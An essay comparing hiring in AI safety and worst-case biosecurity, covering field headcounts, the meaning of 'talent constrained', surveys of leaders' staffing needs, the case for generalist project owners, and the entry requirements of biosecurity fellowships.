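# Recruiting for biosecurity and AI safety: shared shortages, transferable skills and joint programmes

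## Two small fields that hire from the same pool

AI safety is technical, policy and support work meant to prevent severe harm from advanced AI systems. People in the field test new models for dangerous abilities, try to work out what goes on inside them, propose rules for the companies that build them, and run the offices, courses and grant programmes that support this work. Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous biological events, whether natural, accidental or deliberate. A small part of it deals with events severe enough to threaten civilisation or human survival, a danger specialists call global catastrophic biological risk (GCBR).

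Employers in worst-case biosecurity and AI safety share some donors, advertise on some of the same job boards, and interview some of the same people. Funders and recruiters therefore argue about whether the two fields should recruit together and whether people working in one should move to the other.

### The small field inside the large one

People in the broader biosecurity field seldom work specifically on catastrophic risks or engineered pandemics, according to *Preventing catastrophic pandemics*, a guide from the career advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. The guide puts American biodefence spending at $27 billion for 2026, up from an estimated $17 billion in 2019, and cites an estimate of about $130 billion for worldwide spending on preventing and mitigating outbreaks. Very little of this spending is aimed at preventing human extinction.

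Chris Bakerlee, who works on biosecurity at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, thinks the reasons are largely historical. Public health officials have warned of pandemics for decades but mostly treat engineered threats as out of scope or low priority. Biodefence specialists worry about weapons, chiefly those that past state programmes pursued, and many have been reluctant to consider effects far beyond a battlefield.

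Still, mainstream and worst-case biosecurity overlap. A vaccine platform built for ordinary influenza might help in a far worse outbreak, and so might a hospital's stock of masks. Gregory Lewis, a contributor to the 80,000 Hours guide, once estimated that the world spends the equivalent of about $1 billion a year on reducing GCBRs after adjusting for quality, and that most of it comes from work with other aims. The $27 billion is therefore a poor measure of what the small field has to spend, but it does give a sense of the large, established profession next to it, which has its own degrees and career ladders. The guide suggests that newcomers might start in mainstream biosecurity and move to more targeted projects later.

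### What links the two labour markets

The oldest link between the two fields is intellectual. In the 2000s a few scholars, most famously Nick Bostrom, began to treat global catastrophe as a subject in itself, and institutes such as the Future of Humanity Institute and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk grew out of their work. In *The state of global catastrophic risk research*, Jehn, Engler and colleagues (2025) searched a bibliographic database for every document that mentions global catastrophic or existential risk. They found 3,437 and grouped them by how much their reference lists overlap. After they removed irrelevant material, ten clusters remained, including one on AI and one on pandemics.

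Their data also offer slight evidence that researchers move between the subjects. In 2020 the number of new documents on pandemics rose while every other cluster shrank or stayed flat. Jehn and colleagues suggest that people who had studied other catastrophes turned to COVID-19. The data count documents rather than researchers, and this literature is small enough (around 150 documents a year) that a few prolific authors could change the trend. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if a single group of researchers worked on several risks and some of them switched subjects in an emergency.

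The two fields also share a large funder, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until late 2025. According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, it has made more than 140 biosecurity grants, worth over $260 million in total. That is about 1% of one year's American biodefence budget, but it is a large sum for such a small field. Coefficient Giving has recruited for its own AI and biosecurity teams in a single hiring round. It also funds career changes. Its *Request for proposals biosecurity* directs individuals who want to move into its priority areas to a separate fund for career transitions. Because it finances employers, training and career changes in both fields, its view of which field is shorter of people can shape the labour market.

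Candidates also find both fields through the same intermediaries. 80,000 Hours lists biosecurity and AI vacancies on its job board and offers free one-to-one advice on both fields. BlueDot Impact, which runs online courses, has taught both subjects. The effective altruism movement, which tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good, has an opportunities board that sorts openings by cause and by skill. The board's entry for Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals, Biosecurity* has five skill tags, none of which is biology: research, entrepreneur, policy writing, communicator, and organisation building. Someone who browses the board for work that suits a good organiser will therefore see openings in both biosecurity and AI.

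Some of those people are undecided. Tyler John, in *AIxBio looks pretty bad*, writes of candidates who are "ambivalent about what to do" and argues that the next three to five entrepreneurial ones should choose biology over AI. Ajeya Cotra, who had spent years on AI risk at Open Philanthropy, went further in *Ajeya's Quick takes* (October 2025) and proposed that a number of people already in AI safety should probably switch. Both meant generalists, whom employers want for judgement, management, operations or founding ability rather than a scientific speciality. Neither proposal would make sense if the two fields recruited from separate groups.

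An undecided generalist who founds a company to make respirators is a loss to AI safety only if she would otherwise have gone into that field and someone there had a place for her. If every AI safety employer has already turned a graduate down, the field loses nothing when that graduate goes into biosecurity.

Recruiting enlarges the pool when it reaches people who would otherwise have joined neither field. In 2025 Open Philanthropy's biosecurity team was looking for manufacturing and logistics experts and for global health specialists, few of whom were likely to be considering a job in AI policy. The biodefence workforce is another such source, since a government epidemiologist who moves into worst-case planning does not leave a job in AI safety unfilled. Some training also serves both fields. 80,000 Hours observes that they need similar policy skills and that one career can reduce both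 biological and AI risks. The clearest case is AIxBio, where a good hire helps both fields by working on how AI changes biological risk and defence, for example by testing models for dangerous biological knowledge.

### How many people work in each

Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who runs Coefficient Giving's biosecurity programme, gave the lowest estimate of how many people work on worst-case biological scenarios. In an interview of 12 August 2025, he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that there were "basically fewer than 100 people working full-time" on strategies that would cover those scenarios. He offered no list or method to support the estimate.

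Bakerlee, from the same team, counted about 160 people in 2026, a figure he calls rough. He left out people for whom biosecurity is only one part of the job, and people whose work helps somewhat but doesn't aim directly at existential biological risk. He included people who work at organisations squarely focused on that risk, even if they personally care more about ordinary outbreaks.

The two numbers don't show that the field grew by 60% in a year. Snyder-Beattie gave an upper bound off the cuff, and nobody knows whether he was including the office managers and fundraisers whom an organisation-based tally would count. Bakerlee's rule might have given 110 or 160 if applied in August 2025. The field may well have grown, since its main funder was recruiting hard, but showing that would require two counts by the same rule.

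*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, by Stephen McAleese (2025), is the usual source for the size of the AI safety field. In 2022 McAleese had estimated 400 full-time equivalents (part-time work is added up into whole jobs), with 300 in technical research and 100 in other work. He estimates 1,100 for September 2025, with about 600 in technical research and 500 in other work. He searched for organisations with Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI research tool, then visited their websites and estimated the staff of each. For some AI companies, he estimated how many people their published research would have required.

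Readers soon found both undercounts and overcounts in McAleese's figures. He listed 10 people at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, but a researcher there put the technical staff at about 18. The researcher also pointed out that the method misses many Chinese groups and academics who work on safety without the label. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence thought that perhaps a quarter of the 25 people listed there worked on the relevant topics. Apart Research appears twice in the technical table, once with 10 staff and once with 40. The fivefold rise in non-technical staff also looks too steep to be all real growth. More than half of those staff work at organisations that already existed in 2022, so the later list may be more complete.

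The figures for AI companies are the least reliable. Olson (2026) made a rough estimate of their safety staffing in a March Bloomberg column, *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*. Mentat's summary of the column, *Safety's rounding error*, gives her estimate as roughly 373 full-time safety staff among more than 11,000 employees at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI, including about 200 safety staff at OpenAI. McAleese's figures are 25 for OpenAI and 105 for OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic together. Replacing his company figures with hers would add about 270 people to his total, an increase of about a quarter. Neither number is plainly wrong, because there is no agreed definition of whether the field includes engineers who block harmful requests.

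McAleese's count still seems to be the latest that covers the whole field. Newer evidence of demand covers a wider range of jobs. LinkedIn reported in autumn 2026 that job postings related to AI safety had risen 91% in twelve months. The examples in InternetUA's *Компанії різко нарощують найм фахівців із безпеки ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report on the announcement, include jobs of a kind McAleese wasn't counting, such as a child-protection analyst at Anthropic and a strategist for child and family safety policy at Google.

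On the published figures, AI safety is about seven times the size of worst-case biosecurity, but this ratio is unreliable because the two counts use different criteria. Bakerlee excluded anyone who works on pandemics in general, while McAleese included broad institutes such as AI Now and the Ada Lovelace Institute, along with 50 people at the European AI Office. A biosecurity count as broad as McAleese's would include health-security centres and parts of several government agencies, and would be far above 160. Applying Bakerlee's stricter criteria to AI safety would remove many of the policy staff, though more complete company figures would add some people back. AI safety is very probably the larger field, but nobody has measured by how much.

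Although the counts are rough, the small numbers matter for recruitment because a few career decisions can noticeably change biosecurity while barely affecting AI safety. If ten people left AI safety for worst-case biology, AI safety would lose about 1% of its staff on McAleese's count, and biosecurity would gain about 6% on Bakerlee's.

Almost everyone who publishes figures or opinions on these labour markets also recruits for them. Snyder-Beattie's interview went out with a notice that his team was hiring and an application deadline. Bakerlee's tally opens an appeal for people to lead ten projects. 80,000 Hours exists to steer people into these jobs. These recruiters know the fields far better than outsiders do, but they also have an interest in describing a staff shortage.

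### What "talent constrained" means

An organisation faces a talent constraint when it would achieve more with the right extra person than with the money that person costs. 80,000 Hours has similarly called an organisation talent constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more by taking it than by "earning to give", which means working elsewhere, usually for high pay, and donating. Neither definition implies that the organisation has many vacancies or that its jobs are easy to get.

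The idea spread through 80,000 Hours' *Why you should focus more on talent gaps, not funding gaps* (2015), and surveys then seemed to confirm it. 80,000 Hours' *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017) surveyed 38 people, mostly staff of organisations in the movement, about hiring and money. On a scale from 0 to 4, the organisations rated themselves 2.5 for talent constraint and 1.2 for funding constraint. Leaders thought that doubling their pool of good applicants would let them do 49% more good, against 28% for doubling their funding. According to the write-up, many answers were probably gut reactions, and many respondents had answered one of the harder questions in reverse.

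Many readers took "talent gap" to mean that talented people were scarce, and that any talented person would therefore be hired quickly. One job-seeker wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that, after hearing about talent gaps, they had expected a generally capable applicant to find such a job fairly easily. 80,000 Hours tried to correct this misunderstanding in November 2018 with *Think twice before talking about 'talent gaps'* (2018). In April 2019 it added notes to its older articles, conceding that the term had caused confusion and that the pages might mislead anyone who read them alone. It now thought it "much more useful to talk about specific skills and abilities" than about talent in general.

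Fields lack particular kinds of people, and the narrower the requirement, the harder the post is to fill. A persistent gap may therefore be evidence that most people, however able, cannot fill it. 80,000 Hours notes that if a typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, an organisation three times as keen to hire would accept between 3% and 30%, and would still reject most of them.

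The correction also distinguished a shortage of talent from a shortage of money. An organisation can have both or neither, and several in the 2018 survey of leaders said they had neither. Limited management time or uncertainty about its plans may hold such an organisation back instead. Vacancies don't measure a shortage either. When a reader asked Open Philanthropy whether the split of roles in its joint hiring round showed that biosecurity was more talent constrained than AI safety, cwbakerlee answered that it did not, because the numbers reflected only what each team needed at the time.

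METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests what new AI models can do, is a current example that fits the strict definition. Its founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider in the summer of 2026 that she would ideally make the team many times larger, and that METR could already raise the money but was held back by the supply of people. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), relayed the interview and gave METR's staff as 35 and its highest advertised salary as $503,000. McAleese had estimated a staff of 31 a year earlier. The salary suggests that METR is looking for rare senior specialists whom AI companies also want, so it is weak evidence about a good project manager's chances of being hired there. It also supports another of the 2018 points, that higher pay does not always end a shortage.

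Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, summarised the revised view in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs* (2020). He argued that recruiters should think about the specific kinds of people whose shortage holds a field back, rather than about talent in general. Recruiters in biosecurity and AI safety have since begun to name the profiles they need, and one profile is common to both fields.

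## The view that both fields lack the same kind of person

People who hold this view think that both fields have money and workable plans but too few people who can take over a project and finish it, whatever the subject. They think the same person could do this in either field. When Cotra suggested that generalists move from AI to biosecurity, she meant people who are good at operations, analysis, writing and "generally getting shit done".

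A project with a donor and a good plan still needs somebody to hire the first engineer, find a supplier and decide what to drop when time runs short. A virologist or a machine-learning researcher often can't contribute until that person has built a team to join. An additional leader can therefore add more than an additional specialist, by putting several specialists and a large grant to use. Snyder-Beattie and Alley (2022) made this argument for biosecurity in *Concrete biosecurity projects (some of which could be big)*. They thought executive talent might be the biggest constraint, because other people and money can't be used well without it. They wrote that many of the most promising projects were not held back by a shortage of biologists or bioengineers. Tyler John later heard much the same from people in the field. He reports in *AIxBio looks pretty bad* that the plan and the funding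 exist, but people who can run a big project on their own are missing.

### What leaders said they needed

Employers were asking for such people well before the current hiring drives. In 80,000 Hours' *What skills are effective altruist organisations missing* (2017), one leader wanted "competent (experienced!) generalists, as opposed to competent, young up-and-comers". Another wanted people with deep experience in relevant fields, such as biologists and biosecurity specialists.

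80,000 Hours (2018) surveyed 37 leaders from the effective altruism movement, about two-thirds of those it approached. Most answered in June 2018, around the time of a leaders' forum in Oakland. Each chose up to six types of talent that their own organisation would need more of over the next five years, and then up to six for the movement as a whole. The totals below add the two answers together, so a leader who chose operations both times accounts for two of its 41 mentions.

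| Type of talent | Total | Own organisation | Movement as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 41 | 20 | 21 |
| Management | 37 | 20 | 17 |
| Generalist research | 33 | 19 | 14 |
| Government and policy | 30 | 7 | 23 |
| Machine learning and technical AI | 30 | 11 | 19 |
| Founders and entrepreneurs | 23 | 9 | 14 |
| Biology and other life sciences | 7 | 4 | 3 |

The totals favour general skills partly because the survey covered different kinds of organisation. An AI institute and an animal charity both need someone to run the office, but neither is likely to need a virologist. When leaders considered the needs of the movement as a whole, they ranked government and policy experts first and machine learning third, so those answers favour generalists much less. The leaders' accounts of how they choose between candidates are better evidence for the view. They said they chose mostly on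 general mental ability, fit with the team and good judgement, and less on specific skills.

The low count for life sciences could mean that leaders saw little need for biologists. It could also reflect who answered, since five of the named employers worked on AI and none worked solely on biosecurity. Or the movement may already have had enough biologists. 80,000 Hours suspected that existing supply explained most of the low scores for skills such as web development, and it attributed philosophers' two mentions to a glut of philosophy graduates, but it did not offer this explanation for biology.

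The same survey suggests that leaders saw some value in biosecurity expertise. Eighteen of them estimated what Open Philanthropy should pay to add one person able to get a policy research job on GCBRs at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. The median answer was $950,000, compared with $2.5 million for a technical AI safety researcher, though 80,000 Hours warned that these figures are hard to interpret. The make-up of the sample probably explains much of the low count.

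*EA Leaders Forum* (Gertler, 2019) reported a repeat of the talent question, which 33 of the 56 recipients answered. Management, research, setting priorities and government expertise were still in demand, but operations had dropped from first place to sixth. Gertler thought the movement might have begun to close the operations gap, though some respondents were also new. 80,000 Hours later removed operations from its priority career paths, and people who hired for operations jobs disagreed publicly about whether the shortage had ended.

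In a separate 2019 survey of the wider movement, management was second only to software engineering among the areas in which members had at least three years of work experience or graduate study, so the demand for managers looks odd. Either the experienced managers weren't applying, or leaders wanted something that three years of management does not guarantee.

The 2024 survey, described in *Meta Coordination Forum (2024) / Talent Need Survey* (Moss and Sleegers, 2025), asked a different question. It had 25 people rate each skill from 1 to 7 for its value to the movement over the next five years. Leadership and strategy had the highest average, 6.8, and philosophical training had the lowest, 3.0. Management, government expertise and media experience also scored well, while many technical skills scored lower. Rethink Priorities, the research group that ran the survey, cautioned that respondents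 had 30 minutes for the whole questionnaire and that the organisers had chosen whom to invite with branding and funding decisions particularly in mind.

Leaders have therefore asked for good managers for years, even as the question and some of the respondents changed. But the groups were small, and the first two overlapped heavily. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which ran the 2019 forum, conceded that its guests were people its staff thought it useful to bring together, not a definitive set of leaders. None of the surveys was a poll of biosecurity employers. They show that a movement with many causes wants people who can lead, but they don't establish that worst-case biosecurity lacks leaders more than it lacks scientists.

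### Ten biosecurity projects in search of owners

More direct evidence about biosecurity comes from its main funder's 2026 appeal, *10 big projects for reducing bio x-risk*, which opens with Bakerlee's headcount and in effect lists hiring needs. Four projects concern physical protection: stockpiles of protective equipment, instructions for turning bedrooms into clean rooms, instructions for making respirators from household materials, and cheap sensors to check that these work. Four more concern prevention and policy: testing the safeguards of gene-synthesis firms and AI companies, showing policymakers what AI can do in biology, enlarging food stocks, and restricting the creation of mirror bacteria (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). The last two are raising public awareness and finding leaders for all the other projects.

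Each project has a provisional target and a date. For public awareness, one target is to have at least three journalists covering engineered pandemics full time by the end of 2027. Bakerlee wanted every project to have a capable "owner" by the end of 2026, someone who takes personal responsibility for completing it. The owner is also responsible for checking whether the project is worth doing, since Bakerlee offers the list as a set of hypotheses.

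Bakerlee writes that many of the projects would benefit from technical expertise and credentials, but that these are "rarely the binding constraint on progress". He thinks the main bottleneck is commitment, sound judgement and the "generalist agency" to get things done, and that an owner with those qualities can find technical help along the way. He makes exceptions, such as the team that demonstrates AI models to policymakers, which would need credible biology expertise of its own.

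*If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, a post by a member of the Centre for Effective Altruism's groups team writing in a personal capacity, calls for people of any background who work fast and have a record of finishing what they start. It defines agency as "the realisation that you really can just do things". The author especially wants chiefs of staff, founders, people who know government or national security, and people who have worked in supply chains, logistics or distribution, but cautions that many of the post's ideas need far more nuance.

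In these appeals, "generalist" often means little more than "someone who isn't a biologist". It can cover a bright graduate who will try anything, a senior operations director or an engineer. A logistics manager with ten years' experience is hardly a generalist in the ordinary sense. Snyder-Beattie and Alley also advised technically minded people to consider training in branches of engineering outside biology.

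### What a respirator stockpile requires

The first project on Bakerlee's list shows what an owner would do. He would like at least three countries, with a combined population of 500 million or more, to have enough respirators by the end of 2027 to protect all critical workers for at least six months. One organisation, ProEquip, is already working on this for the United States. A new owner would pick another country, preferably one with the industry to develop and export medical countermeasures.

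The equipment already exists. In his interview with Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie showed an elastomeric respirator, a reusable mask with a flexible facepiece and replaceable filters. He said it lasts 20 years in storage, filters out 99% of particles and can be worn for six months without changing the filters. One mask per worker would therefore roughly meet the six-month target. He estimated that covering Norway would cost about $50 million, or around $9 for each of its about 5.6 million inhabitants.

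The owner would first have to decide who counts as a critical worker and how many there are. That depends on how few people can keep the water, power and food supply running, so the owner would need emergency planners and someone who can handle labour statistics. The owner would then choose between persuading the government to pay and raising private money. Bakerlee thinks either might be easier, depending on the country. Lobbying a health ministry takes policy experience and local contacts, while a private stockpile takes fundraising and a legal agreement about who may release the masks.

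After that the work is mostly procurement and logistics. Someone has to compare suppliers, negotiate a contract, inspect the goods, rent warehouses and plan how masks will reach a power-station engineer when drivers are ill and roads are closed. Many commercial supply managers already have these skills, which is why the call for agentic people explicitly includes them.

Some tasks need a specialist. Snyder-Beattie and Alley pointed out in 2022 that masks and suits require training to fit properly, and a mask that leaks at the edges won't protect its wearer as well as it did in the laboratory. An expert in respiratory protection should choose the models and sizes, and write instructions that a frightened person can follow without a trainer. Snyder-Beattie and Alley also worried that a rival country might read an order for 100 million protective suits as preparation for biological warfare.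 They advised the manufacturer to be careful in its public messages and to sell the equipment worldwide, which takes someone with diplomatic sense.

Most of this list supports the generalist view. No single profession covers it, little of it involves biology, and the project would stall without someone to coordinate the parts. But the owner also has to know which expert to ask, and when. Even the people who know the subject best can get an important detail wrong. In the interview, Snyder-Beattie said that America's national stockpile had failed during COVID-19 because its masks had expired and their elastic had broken. He later corrected this in the transcript, saying the main problem was that there were too few masks for essential workers. An owner who relied on the first account might spend the budget on extending the masks' shelf life instead of buying more of them.

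### AI safety's shortage of generalists

Topaz, agucova and Bates give the fullest version of the argument as it applies to AI safety in *AI Safety's Biggest Talent Gap Isn't Researchers. It's Generalists* (April 2026). They argue that the field is short of programme managers, chiefs of staff, recruiters, grantmakers, communications staff and founders, drawing on two years of running training programmes and conversations with about 30 senior leaders. They say a research vacancy often attracts dozens of qualified applicants, while a vacancy outside research may attract hundreds of applications but only zero to five people who meet the core requirements.

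They blame the way people enter the field. More than 20 research fellowships were expected to train between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2026, while seven or so programmes for everyone else were expected to train about 300. An aspiring researcher can move from an introductory course to a series of fellowships and then to a junior post, collecting credentials on the way. Someone who would make a good programme manager has no similar route, and may take a research fellowship because it is the obvious way in.

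Those training figures are weaker evidence of a shortage than they seem. Topaz and colleagues also estimate that AI safety has a few thousand researchers and a few hundred people in other roles. If so, the programmes are training people for each kind of role in roughly the proportions the field already employs. The imbalance looks worse on McAleese's count, where technical researchers only slightly outnumber everyone else, although "everyone else" includes policy researchers. The claim about applicants is better evidence, but it rests on the organisers' experience and on anecdotes from organisations they know. They also had a programme to fill, since the post announced a three-month residency for 15 to 30 generalists.

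Repetition has made the claim sound better established than it is. BlueDot Impact's event page *AI Safety Needs Generalists* calls generalists the field's biggest talent bottleneck and cites two recent analyses that agree. Its comparison of research and non-research vacancies closely follows the wording of Topaz and colleagues, so it can't count as a separate observation.

Another 2026 inquiry found a patchier shortage. It drew on eight interviews, mostly with organisations that work on field-building and governance. One participant who matches candidates with employers said that about half of the roles they filled in a year were close to operations. The leader of a small, established research organisation said that hiring such people was not among its main problems, because a personal referral had recently filled the gap. Several participants said that motivated junior candidates seemed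 plentiful, but that people with years of experience in management, policy or communications were hard to find.

That distinction matters for anyone who reads "we need generalists" as an invitation to apply. Topaz and colleagues believe that ambitious junior people can learn quickly and fill part of the gap. But if the interviewees are right, most of the posts that stay empty need judgement that takes years to acquire, which a three-month programme can't provide.

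Employers' hiring requirements may also cause some of the shortage. Topaz and colleagues list general competence, strong commitment to the mission and a good knowledge of AI safety among the core requirements. Plenty of people outside the field can run a programme, but far fewer have spent time on AI risk. One critic of the interview study suspected that AI safety organisations simply prefer insiders, and objected that every non-technical job is a specialism. Topaz and colleagues partly agree, saying that experienced outsiders can do finance, law and human resources without knowing the field. But they argue that a newcomer without that knowledge would miss the best opportunities in programme or talent management.

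### Recognising the right person in advance

Agency is easy to recognise after a project has succeeded, but when hiring, an employer has to distinguish someone who will finish the job from someone who only starts things confidently. The slogan "You can just do things" doesn't help, because both candidates believe it. Judging agency by results also risks being circular, because people can attribute any success to the leader's agency and conclude from any failure that the field needs someone with more.

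The usual substitute is past achievement. cwbakerlee said that his team at Open Philanthropy was usually less interested in candidates' degrees and years of service than in what they had accomplished for their career stage. This is sensible, but it rewards people who had the savings, contacts or free time to start something. The leaders surveyed in 2024 gave especially high ratings to good judgement, altruism and honesty, and somewhat lower ones to traits related to drive (ambition, grit and work ethic).

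Proponents can reply that employers and funders can judge agency by watching people work, so they don't need to measure it in an interview. Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that biosecurity projects had reasonably good feedback loops, which made them a promising proving ground for entrepreneurship. If a founder has obtained no quotations from suppliers after three months, for example, the funder has some evidence about that founder's agency. The residency for AI safety generalists applies the same idea by having residents pitch and run their own projects under supervision. Coefficient Giving lets anyone submit a short expression of interest in biosecurity funding, and says that people with exciting proposals often ask too late. An open call like this partly lets candidates select themselves, but it will miss capable people who are too modest to apply.

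Trials cost less than bad appointments, but they need experienced supervisors, who may be scarcer than recruits. Trials can also do harm. Bakerlee warns that attempts to shape policy can backfire, and he urges anyone interested in mirror-life policy to speak first to the group that already coordinates it. A person who acts quickly and alone is a liability in that work unless they also know when to wait. His description of the ideal owner includes sound judgement for this reason, though judgement is no easier to test than agency.

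The evidence that generalists succeed is also selective. People hear about founders without biology degrees who built useful organisations, but rarely about those who gave up after a year. Neither the 2022 list nor the 2026 one includes a count of failed attempts. Protective equipment appears on both, first as a new kind of suit and later as a stockpile of existing respirators, but we can't tell from them whether anyone tried to make the suit and gave up. Without a count of failures, nobody can say how often a capable outsider finishes such a project, or whether a specialist would have done better.

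Hiring by existing organisations is a partial test of the generalist view. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, report that the AI team at SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, tripled in size in 2025 by adding research scientists and engineers, so the organisation plainly needed specialists. A proponent could answer that SecureBio managed to find them, which suggests that they weren't the scarcest people in the field, and that somebody first had to build the organisation they joined. Both points are fair, and one team's hiring can't settle the question.

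Specialists also have to check the generalist's work, sometimes from the first day. When a reader asked why several of Bakerlee's projects aim for a thousandfold cut in airborne particles, his answer drew on microbial ecology and how the lungs defend themselves, and he admitted that his team was still uncertain how much protection people would need. A good project manager could meet that target on time without noticing if it was wrong. Proponents reply that a competent owner would consult the experts. That works when the owner knows enough to recognise a doubtful assumption and the experts have time to answer.

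The claim that both fields need the same kind of person is better supported for biosecurity than for AI safety. Tyler John, who wants more entrepreneurs in biosecurity, thinks AI is held back more by a lack of narrower skills such as machine learning, communications and diplomacy. Topaz and colleagues claim that generalists are currently harder to find than researchers, not that they matter more. Some AI safety organisations still can't find enough specialists, as METR's search for senior technical staff shows.

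Even when recruiters in both fields want a generalist, they may disagree about how much that person must already know. Biosecurity's recruiters think a capable person can pick up the necessary context on the job. In the AI safety interviews, several participants thought a senior professional could learn enough about the field in weeks. A reader who had run an AI safety group doubted this, unless the newcomer had a lot of individual mentoring. If weeks are enough, a chief of staff could move between the fields as easily as between two companies, but a generalist from AI safety will start in biosecurity as a beginner if learning the field takes a year or more.

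## The view that they are separate labour markets

Beginners may have less choice between the two fields than experienced organisers do. AI safety has grown partly by recruiting students and recent graduates. Some people in biosecurity doubt that their field can do the same, because its jobs tend to go to people with advanced degrees or years of experience. If they are right, a joint campaign aimed at undergraduates would mostly help AI safety, and biosecurity would do better to approach people with careers in other fields.

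A young newcomer with an interest in policy and almost no biology made this case in an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. The essayist had found biosecurity in 2023 and thought the first steps were easy. Introductory courses and reading lists are plentiful, and some suit high-school students. An interviewee in *Risky Business*, published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington nonprofit that also works on biological threats, gave young professionals the usual advice to take a course and see whether the subject interests them. After that, a student can spend eight to twelve weeks on a research programme or start a side project. The essayist found the gap between these steps and a full-time job much wider than newcomers expect. Young people move from one research assistant post to another, gaining experience that doesn't advance their careers.

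The essayist compared biosecurity with AI safety, where an undergraduate can study the technical material, complete a fellowship and start work at a nonprofit within a year. Student groups at many universities help with ideas and sometimes money. This is the path of the quickest entrants, and AI safety also turns away many qualified people, but biosecurity seems to have few similar cases.

The essayist also complained that young people are told not to waste years on a law degree, a medical degree or a PhD, but then see the senior policy jobs go to lawyers, doctors and PhDs. If many of these jobs take five to ten years of preparation, the essayist wanted recruiters to say so plainly and to point out any faster routes.

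### Why employers might want experience

Laboratory biology is hard to learn outside a laboratory. A student needs a bench, materials, safety training and a supervisor, and may not discover a mistake made on the first day until weeks later. A doctorate is the usual way to get all of this, so an employer who sees one on a CV can assume several years of supervised practice. People also learn government work on the job. A former congressional staffer already knows how Congress works, as the essayist points out, and can start contributing at once.

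A student of AI safety can learn a good deal alone. With a laptop and some rented computing time, they can download an open model, repeat a published experiment and post the code. An employer can then judge the work without asking where the student went to university. A beginner in biosecurity often has nothing similar to show, partly because some of the work is too sensitive to publish.

The essayist thinks that small organisations such as SecureBio and 1Day Sooner, which advocates for medical trials, are too busy to train people and need staff who are useful immediately. *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity* reports that the availability of mentors was the biggest constraint on all of the nearly three mentored research programmes its author has launched. Bakerlee's count of about 160 people in worst-case biosecurity includes everyone in the field who could supervise a beginner, and most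 of them have other work to do.

I would put most weight on the shortage of supervisors, because comparing laboratory work in biosecurity with laptop-based work in AI safety sets the hardest part of biosecurity to enter against the easiest part of AI safety.

The respirator stockpile requires no laboratory work, and SecureBio has advertised two software jobs that require no biology. But someone who wants to advise a senator on AI has to learn how the Senate works. Barriers to entry depend on the kind of work, and both fields include several kinds. Biosecurity may well have a larger share of the work that takes a long time to train for, but nobody has published a count.

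This view is also consistent with the demand for generalists. The project owners Bakerlee wants do not need a biology degree, but they do need good judgement, which a 22-year-old has seldom had the chance to show. Biosecurity could therefore be easy to enter for a 35-year-old logistics manager and nearly closed to a new graduate.

### What the fellowships require

The essayist relied mainly on the entry rules of three fellowships: Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, the Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons and the Horizon Fellowship. The table lists the current rules for Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity and the Horizon Fellowship, and the rule the essayist quoted for the Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons. It also includes several other programmes for comparison.

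| Programme | Who can apply | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity, 2027 | People with a master's or doctorate, current doctoral students, or people with 3 years' relevant work | Part-time workshops and contacts |
| Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons | People with a graduate degree, or doctoral students, in a related field | Funded independent research for up to a year |
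| Horizon junior fellow, 2027 | Typically people with under 3 years' full-time work and no PhD, including students | 6 months at a think tank |
| Horizon fellow, 2027 | Typically people with 3 or more years' relevant work, or a PhD | 12 months in a federal agency, Congress or a think tank |
| Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship | US citizens with an advanced degree and 3–5 years' relevant work | 6 months' full-time work in Washington |
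| Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp, 2026 | People with 10 or more years' professional or advanced academic experience | An online course and 2.5 days in person |
| ERA AIxBiosecurity fellowship, 2026 | Anyone aged 18 or over | 8 weeks' full-time research in Cambridge, England |

The eligibility rules in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship* are the same as when the essayist quoted them, and are a little less strict than they sound. A first-year doctoral student qualifies, as does someone with no graduate degree who has worked in public health for three years, but a new graduate with only a bachelor's degree does not. However, the fellowship is a part-time network for people who mostly have jobs already, so its rules are little evidence of whether an employer would hire a beginner.

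The Fellowship for Ending Bioweapons at the Council on Strategic Risks, a security policy institute, is also a poor test. The Hertz Foundation's *Biosecurity Resources and Opportunities* describes it as a non-resident programme in which early- and mid-career professionals do independent research. Fellows who work alone from home need to know how to do research before they start.

Horizon is the best test of the three because it places people in full-time jobs. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career in Federal* (2026) gives the rules for 2027. Students and recent graduates can apply as junior fellows, on a base salary of $78,000, and a Rutgers careers notice confirms that students who graduate by summer 2027 are eligible. The essayist had reported that Horizon "strongly preferred" a graduate degree or several years' work for placements in Congress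 and the executive branch. Under the 2027 rules, junior fellows cannot take those placements and can only go to think tanks.

Horizon's rules are the same for AI and biotechnology, though, so a graduate who hopes to work on AI in a congressional office faces the same barrier as one who hopes to work on pandemics. Horizon also runs a separate online programme for AI policy, intended for people including mid-career professionals, graduate students, professors and experienced policy staff, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon’s AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)* (2026). Horizon is therefore good evidence that government work rewards experience, but it doesn't show that biosecurity rewards it more than AI safety does.

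Other programmes are more direct evidence for the essayist's view. The National Academies' *Call for Applications NASEM Biotechnology Regulatory Fellowship Program* asks for an advanced degree and several years' work experience, and *Fellowship, Mid-Career Biodefense Bootcamp (2026)* has the highest entry requirements in the table.

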